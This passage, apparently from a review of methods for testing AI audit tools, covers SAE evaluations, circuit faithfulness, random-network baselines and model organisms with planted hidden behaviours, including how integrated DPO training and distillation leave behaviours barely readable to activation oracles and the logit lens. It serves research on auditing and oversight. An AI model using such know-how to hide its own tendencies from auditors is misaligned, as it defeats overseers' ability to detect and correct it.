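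The activations differ as well. Directions are more crowded with 3,200 in 100 dimensions than with SynthSAEBench's 16,384 in 768. A typical feature's cosine similarity to its closest neighbour is roughly 0.35 in the smaller space and 0.15 in the larger one, so there are more ways to rebuild an activation from the wrong features in the smaller space. The rarest features there are also active only about three times in a million samples, compared with once in 2,000 on SynthSAEBench.

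Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four designs on SynthSAEBench. TopK again came out best, with an average best match of 0.64 when it could use 20 features at once and 0.83 when it could use 100. Matryoshka came last, at 0.31 and 0.38. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had found that Matryoshka SAEs generally recovered features best on the same benchmark. The teams used different training settings and matching scores, and either could explain the reversal. A developer choosing an SAE for an audit should therefore repeat the comparison with the settings it will use, instead of relying on a published ranking.

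### Faithfulness and the rest of the network

The usual score for a circuit is its faithfulness, which measures how closely the model's output stays the same when only the circuit works normally. The tester replaces every signal from outside the circuit, runs the model and compares the two sets of probabilities for the next token. A common comparison is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σₜ p(t) log [p(t) / q(t)],

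where p(t) is the intact model's probability for token t and q(t) is the probability with only the circuit working. D is zero when the two agree completely, and a lower average D means higher faithfulness. The replacement signals may come from another prompt, be averages over many prompts, or be zeros.

These replacements also change what the circuit's own components receive. Suppose a component becomes active only when its inputs add up to more than 4. In the intact model, it gets 3 from inside the circuit and 2 from outside, so it is active. If the tester sets the outside signals to zero, the component gets only 3 and stays inactive. A circuit with this component may then look unfaithful, even though the intact model relies on the component. A different circuit might score higher because it contains a backup component that needs no outside input, even if the intact model hardly uses that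 backup.

In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this effect context distortion. They compared pairs of equal-sized circuits for the same task, measuring each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts and its behaviour on 100 others. The behaviour score was usually the share of answers that matched the intact model's, and it was always measured with replacement signals from other prompts. They then counted how often the circuit with the worse behaviour score had the higher faithfulness, and classed those pairs as misranked.

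The circuits came from four automatic discovery methods. ACDC removes connections that turn out to have little effect on the output, EAP and EAP-IG estimate each connection's effect from gradients, and Edge-SP learns by training which connections to keep. The table gives the share of misranked pairs on four tasks in ordinarily trained language models, such as naming the recipient in a sentence or completing an acronym:

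| Discovery method | Signals from other prompts | Average signals | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 18.8% | 42.9% |

A coin toss would misrank half of the pairs if there were no ties, so faithfulness measured with zeros was not much better than chance here. The rates of 13.2–24.4% with signals from other prompts are less alarming than they look, because the favoured circuit's behaviour in those misranked pairs was worse by only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points on average, or one to two prompts in 100. Many of the pairs were therefore nearly tied, and some may have been misranked by chance.

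Larger errors occurred in a separate experiment, in which the researchers made circuits by swapping components in and out of published ones rather than using a discovery method. In the ordinarily trained models, 333 of 2,879 misrankings with signals from other prompts involved a loss of at least 5 points, compared with 10,607 of 16,234 with zeros. In one InterpBench network, zeros caused 70% of pairs to be misranked, with an average loss of 55 points, perhaps because zeroing removes constants that these networks can learn to rely on.

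To test whether the replacements caused the errors, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs from the discovery methods' output. Each pair had a difference in behaviour of at least half a point and was misranked on both sets of prompts. They then restored some of the intact model's signals outside the circuits, trying up to 50 combinations per pair. For 96 of the 100 pairs, at least one combination reversed the misranking on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the eligible groups of signals was enough.

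This is good evidence that context distortion can cause misranking, but not that it causes 96% of all misrankings. The researchers chose persistent cases, and a search needed only one success in 50 attempts. They also point out that restored signals may supply information that the circuit would not compute by itself, so restoration cannot simply become the new measure of faithfulness. Their behaviour score has a similar limit, since a circuit can give the same answers as the model without being the mechanism the model uses.

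The table still gives testers reason to doubt that a circuit is the right one if it is the most faithful with only one type of replacement. Changing the score's formula helps less than changing the type of replacement. When Geng and colleagues compared three versions of the faithfulness score on the discovery methods' output, all three ranked the worse circuit higher in 1,354 of 15,948 comparisons.

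### A dead salmon in a brain scanner

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found voxels in the salmon's brain whose signals predicted the emotional content of the photographs. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper named after the experiment, attributes the mistake to a missing correction for multiple comparisons.

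Brain-scan software tests each voxel separately, and random noise will occasionally make one look responsive. If each test has a false-alarm probability α, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n tests is

1 − (1 − α)ⁿ.

With a threshold of 5%, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% for 20 independent tests and more than 99% for 100. A stricter threshold of 1 in 1,000 still gives about ten false alarms in a scan with 10,000 voxels. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in 10,000 voxels below 5% would require a threshold of 0.000005 for each voxel. With a threshold this strict, the analysis will miss weak effects that are real.

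An auditor who searches an SAE for suspicious features faces the same problem. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B. Suppose the auditor tests each feature in such an SAE for a difference between transcripts with and without misconduct, at a threshold of 1 in 1,000. About 74 features will pass even if none is related to misconduct. If one of them happens to be labeled "concealment", it will look like an explanation of the misconduct.

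### Random networks as blanks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses networks with random weights in place of the salmon. Such a network has learned nothing, so a tool that reports a learned mechanism in it is wrong. The paper lists kinds of tool that other researchers have found making this mistake, including saliency methods, probes, SAEs and circuit discovery.

It also proposes a test. The tester applies the tool to the trained network and records a score, such as a probe's accuracy, then repeats the whole procedure on B randomised copies. The p-value is

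p = (1 + number of randomised copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If 12 of 100 copies match or beat the trained network, p is 13/101, or about 0.13, which is weak evidence that the result depends on training. With B copies, the smallest possible p is 1/(B + 1), so getting below 0.05 takes at least 20 copies.

In one experiment, researchers trained probes to tell positive from negative film reviews using the activations of BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. A random network gives each word its own arbitrary pattern of numbers, and a probe can learn that the patterns for words like "awful" go with bad reviews. The probes' success therefore shows that the activations contain information about the words, but it isn't evidence either way on whether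 BERT has worked out the sentiment.

The results for parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, were more favourable. Probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the randomised copies, although by much less than they beat a simple guess. In a third experiment, probes predicted the location of places from the activations of Pythia, a small open model. The model's initial word representations already explained about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. The later layers added to this, and by the end the trained model was clearly ahead of copies with random layers.

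Correcting for multiple comparisons would have removed the salmon's apparent brain activity, but it would not have helped with the film reviews, because the mistake there was using guessing as the baseline, which the probes really did outperform.

Some researchers prefer to judge a tool by its usefulness rather than by whether its explanations are true. The paper grants that this view has merit but argues that a test of usefulness can produce the same false positives if it doesn't include a blank. It exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses, from this requirement. An audit can include both exploratory work, such as picking out transcripts for people to read, and findings that need a blank, such as a public statement that a model recognised a test.

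Claims that two models share a circuit also need to be tested against a blank. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, extracted circuits from two versions of a small model that predicts steps in logical proofs. The circuits appeared to share many of their top ten attention heads, but many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when the researchers broke the ties at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was sometimes close to a random baseline.

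### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues used random parts to test the scores for SAEs on real language models. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. The researchers restricted training in three versions. The first kept random decoder directions fixed. The second kept a random encoder fixed, apart from the activation thresholds. The third, called soft-frozen, let the decoder directions move only while their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at 0.8 or more. Everything else was trainable, and every SAE trained on the same 500 million tokens. If the scores measure whether an SAE has learned the right features, the fully trained SAE should score much higher than the restricted versions.

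These are the results for a BatchTopK SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three training runs:

| SAE | Explained variance | Probing with one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen directions | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Fixed random directions | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Fixed random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Causal editing tests whether someone can use SAE features to change one fact without disturbing others, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan but still output that Parisians speak French. A fourth score, interpretability, measures how well a language model can use a written description of a feature to predict when that feature is active. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 on interpretability, and the best handicapped version scored 0.87.

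The headline scores are close, at 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. However, the comparisons don't all use the same handicapped SAE. The version with fixed random directions did best on probing and poorly on editing, while the soft-frozen version did the reverse. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had an interpretability score above 0.7.

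The researchers' explanation for the probing result resembles the salmon case. The test picks the single best feature for each concept from tens of thousands, so some features will match by chance.

"Soft-frozen" also allows more learning than the name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that starting point, so each feature can move well towards a true one. But this movement cannot fully explain the scores. When the researchers raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which lowers the 0.6 to about 0.31, the probing score fell only from 0.66 to 0.64 and the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68.

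### The case for trained SAEs

Defenders of SAEs can point first to the statistics in the same paper. Across two language models and three layers, fully trained SAEs were significantly better than the handicapped versions in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. They were better in all 30 on explained variance. With only three training runs each, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence that the two perform equally well.

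Completely random SAEs also do clearly worse than fully trained ones. Chanin took a publicly released SAE for Gemma 2 2B, randomised all of its weights and adjusted the threshold so that the same number of features was active. On a reduced version of SAEBench, the scores were:

| SAE | Probing with five features | Interpretability | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.858 | 0.790 | 0.697 |
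| Directions shuffled | 0.857 | 0.790 | 0.290 |
| All weights random | 0.744 | 0.694 | 0.291 |

The original SAE did clearly better than the random SAE on every score, so training does achieve something. But the random SAE's 0.744 for probing would look good to anyone who compared it only with the 0.5 expected from guessing. Shuffling the directions did not change the probing or interpretability scores, because both depend only on when features are active. Neither score can therefore show what would happen if an auditor steered the model with those features. The causal editing score does depend on the directions, and it fell sharply when they were shuffled.

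The small gaps may also reflect imprecise scores. In Chanin's tests on a similar SAE, one-feature probing scores from two single runs had to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between 0.72 and 0.69 is smaller. Averaging three runs reduces the noise, but a modest real advantage could still go unnoticed.

Korznikov and colleagues discuss another objection, that features may be meaningful in groups even if single ones are not. They answer that when a probe could use five features, trained SAEs were only 3.0–7.9% ahead of the best handicapped version. They add that researchers usually label and steer features one at a time, so a defence based on groups would not support that practice. Their reply is fair, though five features is a rather small group.

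The paper describes its results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". The evidence supports little beyond that criticism. A high interpretability score does not show that an SAE has found the model's own features. A developer relying on an SAE in an audit should also train the handicapped versions and compare them all on the audit task itself. If the half-random SAE flags the same transcripts, the learned features have added little.

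### Blanks for an audit tool

An audit tool needs several blanks, because each one exposes a different kind of false alarm:

| Blank | What it keeps | What a false alarm reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | The input text and the network's layout | The tool reports learned structure where there is none |
| Shuffled labels | The trained model and its real activations | The tool finds patterns by chance or by memorising examples |
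| Matched clean model | The same extra training, without the planted behaviour | The tool reacts to traces of the training itself |

Random weights are a good test for tools that the tester can fit afresh to each network, such as probes, SAEs and circuit discovery, but a poor one for an activation oracle. A random network's activations look nothing like those the oracle was trained on, so a finding of nothing unusual doesn't show how the oracle behaves on a working model. The tester can use a milder alternative, such as randomising one block of layers or taking a checkpoint from partway through training.

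Shuffled labels are a suitable blank for anything learned from labelled examples. To check a probe meant to detect deception, the tester reassigns the labels "honest" and "deceptive" at random, trains a new probe, measures its accuracy on fresh examples and repeats this many times. If the real probe is no more accurate than most of these, it has probably learned nothing general. If the auditor used the real labels to pick the best of 73,728 features, the tester must use the shuffled labels to pick again after every shuffle. But this blank would not have caught the problem with the film reviews, because the words in a review do predict its label.

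Matched clean models matter most for test models with planted behaviours. Planting a behaviour takes extra training, which changes the model in other ways. An AuditBench model, for example, has also been trained not to confess. If the only clean model in the test is the original Llama, a tool could separate the two groups perfectly by detecting that extra training. A proper counterpart would start from the same model and have the same number of training steps, the same style of conversation and similar training to deny accusations, but no planted behaviour.

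Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, show how much ordinary training can change a model's internals. They planted no behaviour, but trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to call software functions, in four runs with different random seeds. For each model they listed the 10,000 strongest links between SAE features in two layers. They defined the distance between two models as the share of links on either list that appeared on only one. The trained models were 0.057–0.061 from the original and 0.034–0.038 from one another, more than half as far, although they differed only in random seed. With a different training method, which teaches a model to prefer some answers to others, the two ranges overlapped. An auditor who compared one such model with its original could easily mistake random variation for an effect of the training data.

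Rebuilding the list of links on a different type of graphics processor changed the list about as much as retraining the model did, so a tester should process planted and clean models on the same type of processor.

The number of models limits what such a comparison can prove. Chen and colleagues show that if k retrained models all lie further from the original than from one another, the p-value can be no lower than 1/(k + 1), however large the difference. With four retrained models the p-value is at least 0.2, and reaching 0.05 takes 19. Comparing a planted group with a clean group takes fewer models. With four models in each group, a tool that cannot tell planted models from clean ones will score all four planted models above all four clean ones only once in 70 times, because there are 70 ways to choose four models out of eight. This gives a p-value of about 0.014. Such a result is good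 evidence that the tool detects some difference between the groups, but it doesn't give a precise false-alarm rate.

The tester has to decide what counts as an alarm before measuring that rate. Many tools always return something: a model diff has a largest difference, an SAE has a most active feature, and an activation oracle will usually answer a question about what a model is hiding. The tester should use the same questions and the same alarm rule on the clean models as on the planted ones, and should hide which models are clean from the people or AI models that judge the output. When the behaviour is rare, the rate of alarms on clean models largely determines whether an alarm is worth acting on.

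## Whether test models are realistic enough

Matched clean models show whether a tool reacts to extra training in general, but not whether the training made the planted behaviour unusually easy to find. There is good reason to suspect that it does. Researchers usually plant a behaviour by narrow fine-tuning, which means training a finished model on examples that all concern one subject. A naturally trained model picks up its tendencies from a large and varied set of data. If narrow fine-tuning leaves traces that ordinary training doesn't, a tool can score well on test models by detecting those traces and then find nothing in a real audit.

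### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for such traces in 33 test models, built from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty of the test models had learned false facts from invented documents. The others gave harmful advice, kept a word secret in a guessing game or, in one case, preferred cats after training only on sequences of numbers.

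The researchers ran each test model and its original on 10,000 random web texts and recorded the activations h in the middle layer at the first five tokens. For each token position j they computed

δⱼ = average over all texts of (hⱼ in the test model − hⱼ in the original).

Averaging cancels most of what depends on a particular text and leaves what the fine-tuning added across all texts. The researchers read δ with the logit lens and with Patchscope, which inserts δ into a short prompt and records the words the model predicts next. They also steered the test model with δ while it answered unrelated requests. When they asked the cat model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its answer included a "cozy cat coffee".

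An AI agent then used these readings to work out what each model's fine-tuning had been about. With the readings and five exchanges with the models, it identified the broad subject for 91% of the test models. Without the readings, it identified 39%, even with 50 exchanges. It scored at least four out of five, which required specific details, on 30% of the models with the readings and 1% without them.

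Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking on every input. To test this, they reset the activations along δ to the original model's values. This made the models worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, as expected. Two of the three models tested also got better at predicting ordinary web text, so the constant signal had been hurting those predictions. The third got slightly worse, but resetting an unrelated direction had a similar effect.

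Broad training, like the training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant, left little or no readable trace. A tool that compares activations therefore has an advantage on these test models that it would not have on most naturally trained ones.

The traces mostly disappeared when Minder and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the training data. They kept 40,000 documents with false facts and added up to 80,000 unrelated texts. Even 4,000 unrelated texts weakened the traces considerably, and with 40,000 the agent's average grade no longer exceeded two points in any setting. But the models also learned the false facts less well, especially Llama 3.2 1B. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted behaviour.

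### Integrated training and distillation

Szablewski and colleagues tested how much the training method affects what tools can find. They planted their three behaviours (false cake facts, a preference for Italian food and a fixation on submarines) in OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B using seven methods, giving 42 test models. Another 14 repeat the OLMo cake models with the training data in a different order, and five repeat submarine models with newly generated data, for a total of 61. Within each behaviour, they matched the quirk expression rates.

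Six of the methods start from a finished model and train it further on example conversations, documents or preference pairs, each with or without an equal amount of unrelated data. A preference pair contains a better and a worse answer to the same prompt. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses these pairs to make the better answer more likely relative to the worse one.

The seventh method, integrated training, changes part of the model's original training instead of adding to it. This is possible with OLMo because its developers published their training data. It has three steps:

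1. Take the checkpoint from just before the developers' own DPO stage.
2. Change or add a small share of that stage's 378,301 preference pairs, so that the better answer shows the behaviour. For Italian food, the researchers rewrote the better answer in about 1.2% of the pairs. For the other two behaviours they brought in or generated pairs amounting to about 2%.
3. Run the whole DPO stage on the altered data.

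The model then learns the behaviour along with everything else in that stage. For Gemma, the researchers had to add a DPO stage with OLMo's data to the finished model, which imitates real training less closely.

They also made 96 further models by distillation, in which one model learns from another's answers:

1. A model with the behaviour, the teacher, answers prompts on the relevant topic.
2. The researchers take a clean model from the other family as the student, so OLMo learns from Gemma and Gemma from OLMo. Within one family, a student can pick up its teacher's traits even from unrelated text.
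3. They train the student on the teacher's answers, whether or not a given answer shows the behaviour. For half of the students, they add the same teacher's answers to general prompts.
4. They stop when the student shows the behaviour about as often as the teacher does.

### One behaviour, very different readings

The researchers tried four tools on these models: activation oracles, steering, the logit lens and the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens is a variant of the logit lens that corrects for how representations change between layers. In the main tests, they applied each tool to the difference between a test model's activations and those of an earlier checkpoint.

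For the activation oracles, they collected these differences on 20 prompts unrelated to the behaviour. An AI investigator read the oracle's descriptions and guessed the behaviour without knowing it, and AI judges with the right answer marked the guesses. Average accuracy was as follows:

| Test models | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|
| All trained models | 41.1% |
| Integrated training only | 10.8% |
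| All students of trained teachers | 16.3% |
| Students of conversation-trained teachers | 28.9% |
| Students of document-trained teachers | 21.7% |
| Students of teachers with DPO added afterwards | 6.0% |
| Students of integrated teachers | 4.8% |

The last two figures are barely distinguishable from failure. When the researchers had judges mark guesses about models with a different behaviour, the upper limits on false credit were 2.7–6.4% at one of the two layers they used. The other figures slightly overstate performance, because they come from whichever layer worked better for each model, and an auditor would not know which layer that was.

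All the students learned from conversations by the same method, so the gap between 28.9% and 6.0% must come mainly from what their teachers wrote. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning data often has an unnatural style, which makes a test model easier to read, and that a student learning from a teacher's ordinary answers does not inherit that style, but they did not test this explanation directly. Distillation doesn't always make a behaviour harder to find. Students of ordinary models that had only been told to show the behaviour scored fairly high, although some of these students also showed it on unrelated prompts.

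The logit lens results show how much the method can matter for a single behaviour. The next table gives the total probability that the lens assigned to relevant words, at the best of three layers, in the OLMo models:

| Training method | Submarines | Cake facts |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated DPO | 3.4% | 0.20% |
| DPO afterwards, mixed data | 9.5% | 0.03% |
| DPO afterwards, unmixed | 20.8% | 0.07% |
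| Conversations, mixed data | 16.2% | 0.01% |
| Conversations, unmixed | 68.7% | 0.04% |
| Documents, mixed data | excluded | 2.1% |
| Documents, unmixed | excluded | 2.4% |

All five submarine models mention submarines in 75–81% of relevant responses, yet the lens readings differ by a factor of 20. A tester would think the lens excellent after building only the unmixed conversation model, but poor after building only the integrated model. The methods rank differently on the cake facts, where the conversation models are among the least readable.

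The ranking of methods doesn't reliably carry over between base models either. It was similar in OLMo and Gemma for Italian food but quite different for cakes. The most consistent result is that integrated training gave the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering, across every behaviour and both base models. With the logit lens, the integrated model ranked first for Italian food, but at a layer where the readings for that behaviour did not rise above the noise.

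Submarine models trained on newly generated examples were also generally harder to read than those trained on adapted ones. Changing the order of the training data made little difference, which suggests that the gaps between methods are not just luck. However, the researchers checked this only for the cake facts. They left SAEs out of the main comparison because SAEs did so badly on the Gemma models. On general prompts, only one of 12 models gave a reading above the noise.

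### Does mixing in other data help?

Szablewski and colleagues mixed in far more unrelated data than the smallest amount that had worked in the earlier study, but did not reproduce its result. In eight comparisons with activation oracles, mixing made the behaviour much harder to find in two, much easier in two, and made little difference in four. The logit lens results leaned moderately towards the behaviour being harder to find in mixed models.

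The disagreement may come partly from how the researchers controlled the strength of the behaviour. Minder and colleagues kept the number of relevant documents fixed, so some of their mixed models learned the false facts less strongly. Szablewski and colleagues instead matched how often the models expressed the behaviour. Their mixed DPO model for cakes needed about 6,750 cake examples to reach a rate similar to the unmixed model's with 2,688. The extra examples may have restored some of the signal that mixing had diluted. This cannot be the whole explanation, because two of the three language models in Minder's study lost most of their traces with much less weakening of the false facts. The two studies also used different tools, and about 36% of the chat data that Szablewski's team used for mixing were duplicates.

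Mixing in chat data can also add traces. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, planted biases about patients' sex, age and race in a model that answers medical questions. In all six comparisons, mixing in chat data made the model's written reasoning easier to tell apart from the original model's, because the reasoning picked up the style of the chat data. With one dataset, 11.1% of its reasoning used bullet lists, compared with 1.5% in the original. They advise against mixing unless there is a specific reason to do it.

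In these models, the activation differences hardly revealed the bias even without unrelated data mixed in, so there was nothing for the mixing to fix. A tester should therefore first measure whether the differences reveal the bias, and add unrelated data only if they do.

### When there is no earlier model to compare

Most of the good results above depend on a reference model. For the submarine models, the logit lens assigned up to 68.7% to relevant words when applied to the difference between the test model and an earlier checkpoint, but less than 0.1% at all three layers when applied to the test model alone. Activation oracles also did better with a reference. Without a reference, the choice of training method mattered less, at least for Italian food, where the oracle's scores were roughly the same for every method.

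The choice of reference model can also change the result. Szablewski and colleagues compared each model either with its ancestor, the last checkpoint before DPO training, or with a sibling that went through normal DPO without the planted behaviour. Oracles and steering usually gave similar results with both, but the logit lens often did not. Minder and colleagues found that their agent did about as well when the reference was the raw language model from before chat training, probably because the narrow fine-tuning came last and its effects outweighed the other differences between the models.

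A developer auditing its own model normally has earlier checkpoints to compare it with. An outside auditor may have only the finished model, with no related model for comparison unless somebody pays for a second training run. Even with a checkpoint, the comparison shows only what changed after it was saved. If the model already had a tendency by then, subtracting the two sets of activations removes most of the evidence. A developer who suspects that a behaviour comes from the earliest stage of training therefore cannot rely on scores from tests in which the behaviour always appeared between the two checkpoints.

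### Realistic in which respect?

A test model can resemble a naturally trained one in some ways but not others, and the easiest to check is how it behaves outside the planted behaviour. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried*, an informal research note from 2026, reports that many released test models follow instructions less well than their originals and have less coherent preferences. Some also recite their training data. In AuditBench models built on Qwen and trained on documents, 15.2% of completions mentioned the fictional assistant or its fictional laboratory, although nobody had told the model to play that role. In a sample of these completions, 41% had nothing to do with the prompt, and about half of those went on to describe the hidden behaviour as documented fact. That is about 3% of all completions, so an auditor could find the hidden behaviour simply by collecting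 enough text.

A member of the AuditBench team replied that the Qwen models played little part in its work and that its main results came from Llama. Another commenter objected that some of the supposed damage is intended behaviour, since a model trained to be poetic or flattering will follow precise instructions less well. Both replies are reasonable, but the leaks are still a problem for anyone who tests a tool on the leaking models.

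Interpretability tools sometimes work better on models that behave more naturally. Wang and colleagues rechecked 19 of Szablewski's OLMo models and found that the logit lens tended to work better on those that had kept more general knowledge (rank correlation 0.76) and chat quality (0.61). In their own medical models, the Jacobian lens revealed less about the sex bias when chat quality was higher, and more about the race bias when medical accuracy was higher. They also retrained 80 of the Pando models with DPO, which repaired much of the damage to their chat ability and reasoning. The logit lens tended to improve most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, so damage to the models may explain part of its failure on Pando. These results are correlations, and Wang and colleagues warn that their measures are only proxies for realism and that a developer could score well on them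 without making a model more realistic in any useful sense.

Two models can behave alike and still have different training histories. Integrated training most closely resembles how a developer might instil a tendency by accident, but it changes only one late stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect that behaviours learned earlier would be harder to detect, but nobody has yet tested this with these methods. Outsiders can't judge how closely any test model's history matches a commercial model's, because the leading developers don't publish their training data.

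How a model was trained affects its internal statistics. By the distance measure that Chen and colleagues used, 29 steps of DPO moved a model only 0.032–0.036 from its original, compared with 0.057–0.061 for 29 steps of training on example answers. Testing a comparison tool only on models trained on examples may therefore give it a larger change to find than DPO would. The distance does not measure how readable a change is, but the smaller distance for DPO is consistent with the low oracle scores for integrated DPO.

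The test models are also smaller than many that developers release. OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B are probably too small for elaborate deception, and a preference for risotto is a fairly weak substitute for a hidden goal. In the study by Minder and colleagues, the agent's success did not clearly depend on which language model it examined. This is mildly reassuring about traces of narrow fine-tuning in models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, but it is little evidence about subtler behaviours or much larger models.

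Finally, the test has to give auditors the same access they will have in a real audit. If they won't have an earlier checkpoint or access to the model's internals, the test must withhold these too, however realistic the test models are.

### Which kind matters for which claim

A tester who relies on the lower-bound argument to show that a tool is weak can use quite unrealistic models. Traces of narrow fine-tuning strengthen such a result, because they make the tool's task easier and it still fails. For example, the models mentioned submarines in three quarters of relevant answers, yet the logit lens without a reference found almost nothing on other topics. But if fine-tuning has damaged a model's ability to explain itself or represent what it knows, a sound tool may fail for that reason.

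If a tool is claimed to detect tendencies that arise during ordinary training, the test model's training history and internal statistics matter most, because the tool reads these. Natural behaviour is not enough, just as lifelike anatomy was not enough in the printed neck. Szablewski's five submarine models all produced coherent text, revealed little in unrelated conversation and showed the behaviour at similar rates, but their logit lens results differed twentyfold.

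Some test models are meant to be harder than real cases rather than realistic. Francis Rhys Ward's *Three types of model organism* (2026) distinguishes worst-case models, which stress-test a safety method; natural models, which show how a failure could arise in realistic training; and constructed models, in which researchers directly build the feared property to study it. A worst-case model doesn't need to be realistic if it is harder than the real case. Commenters pointed out that testers often only hope this is true, and Ward replied that they need good reasons to believe it. A student of a DPO teacher is a hard case for today's activation oracles but might be an easy one for another tool, so testers can't simply call it a worst case.

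A lower score does not make a test model more realistic. The case for integrated training's realism does not depend on its score, because the method imitates a real training stage. The main argument for distillation is that it produces models that are hard to read. Nobody has measured how well the same tools can read naturally acquired tendencies, so 41.1%, 10.8% and 4.8% are all possible guides to performance in a real audit. The true figure could be higher than all three, for example if a tendency that a large model acquires over months of training is stronger and better organised than any that half an hour of fine-tuning can plant.

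### Varying the construction

Nobody knows which way of building test models comes closest to reality, so a tester should use several and report the result for each. Szablewski and colleagues recommend varying the training objective, the data mixture and the base model, including distilled students, and matching the expression rates. Ward similarly argues that if several independent ways of constructing models lead to the same behaviour, the real system is more likely to show it too. A tool that works on models trained on conversations, documents and preference pairs, and on students distilled from them, probably does not depend on the peculiarities of one training method.

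Small models need only modest computing time. Each run that starts from a finished model took about half an hour on one A100, a high-end graphics processor. Using four such methods to plant three behaviours in each of two base models would take about 12 processor-hours, plus further attempts to match the expression rates. Integrated training took about four hours on four of the faster H100s, so one run for each of the three behaviours would add 48 processor-hours. Szablewski's whole project used roughly 192 hours on H100s and 62 on A100s.

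For a model with 70 billion parameters, the same runs would take about 70 times as many hours if compute grows in proportion to model size. The 12 hours would become 840, and the 48 about 3,400. A large developer can easily afford that, and it is also the only party that can run integrated training on its own data. A small outside group would probably have to settle for distilled students and a few small integrated models.

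Much of the saving from using a single method is illusory, because extra models made by one method add no independent cases for a claim about other methods. If the budget allows only eight models, an auditor would learn more from four methods with two behaviours each than from one method with eight behaviours, unless the claim is specifically about a range of behaviours.

The report should give the tool's score for each training method next to the expression rate, and state whether the tool had a reference model. An average alone can hide large differences between methods. Activation oracles averaged 41.1% on the trained models but scored only 10.8% for integrated training, which is the figure a developer should look at first if it is worried about its preference data introducing a tendency by accident. A naturally trained model's score could fall above or below the range across methods,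 so that range should not be treated as a confidence interval.

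## Testing the tool in the hands of an auditor

An auditor can reach the wrong answer even when an interpretability tool finds the right evidence. Radiologists had this problem with software for reading mammograms. The software did well when researchers scored its output directly, and American clinics came to spend more than $400 million a year on it, but large studies of routine use found no clear benefit.

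### Computer-aided detection in mammography

Computer-aided detection (CAD) marks suspicious areas on a mammogram for a radiologist to check. The US Food and Drug Administration approved the first system, ImageChecker, in June 1998. The agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record describes it as a guard against oversights, with the radiologist looking at the marks after reading the mammogram unaided. Oncology NEWS International's *FDA Approves ImageChecker Computer System* reported at the time that the device had helped radiologists detect almost 88 cancers in 100, up from about 80.

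Much of the early evidence came from selected mammograms. Burhenne and colleagues (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, collected earlier mammograms from women whose cancers were found at a later screening. Panels of radiologists judged that 115 of these women should have been called back the first time, and the software marked the cancer in 89 (77%) of these cases. This shows that the software could point to cancers that radiologists had overlooked, but not that the same radiologists would have called the women back if they had seen the marks among many false ones.

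In 2007, a team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, found that CAD had not improved accuracy at the clinics using it, as AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* recounts. The team had followed 222,135 women at 43 clinics in three states from 1998 to 2002. Seven of the clinics installed CAD in that period, which let the team compare their results before and after. The article itself is about a rival study by Gromet, who found that CAD made a single reader more sensitive with only a small rise in recalls, when women are called back for more tests.

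In a later, larger study, *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015) analysed 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. They used cancer registries to find out which women were diagnosed with cancer within a year. The radiologists included 107 who had read some mammograms with CAD and some without.

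| Comparison | Measure | Without CAD | With CAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton's team, seven clinics | Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% |
| | Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% |
| | Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.15 | 4.20 |
| | Biopsies per 1,000 | 14.7 | 17.6 |
| Lehman and colleagues, all radiologists | Sensitivity | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| | Specificity | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| | Cancers found per 1,000 | 4.1 | 4.1 |
| Lehman and colleagues, the 107 who did both | Sensitivity | 89.6% | 83.3% |
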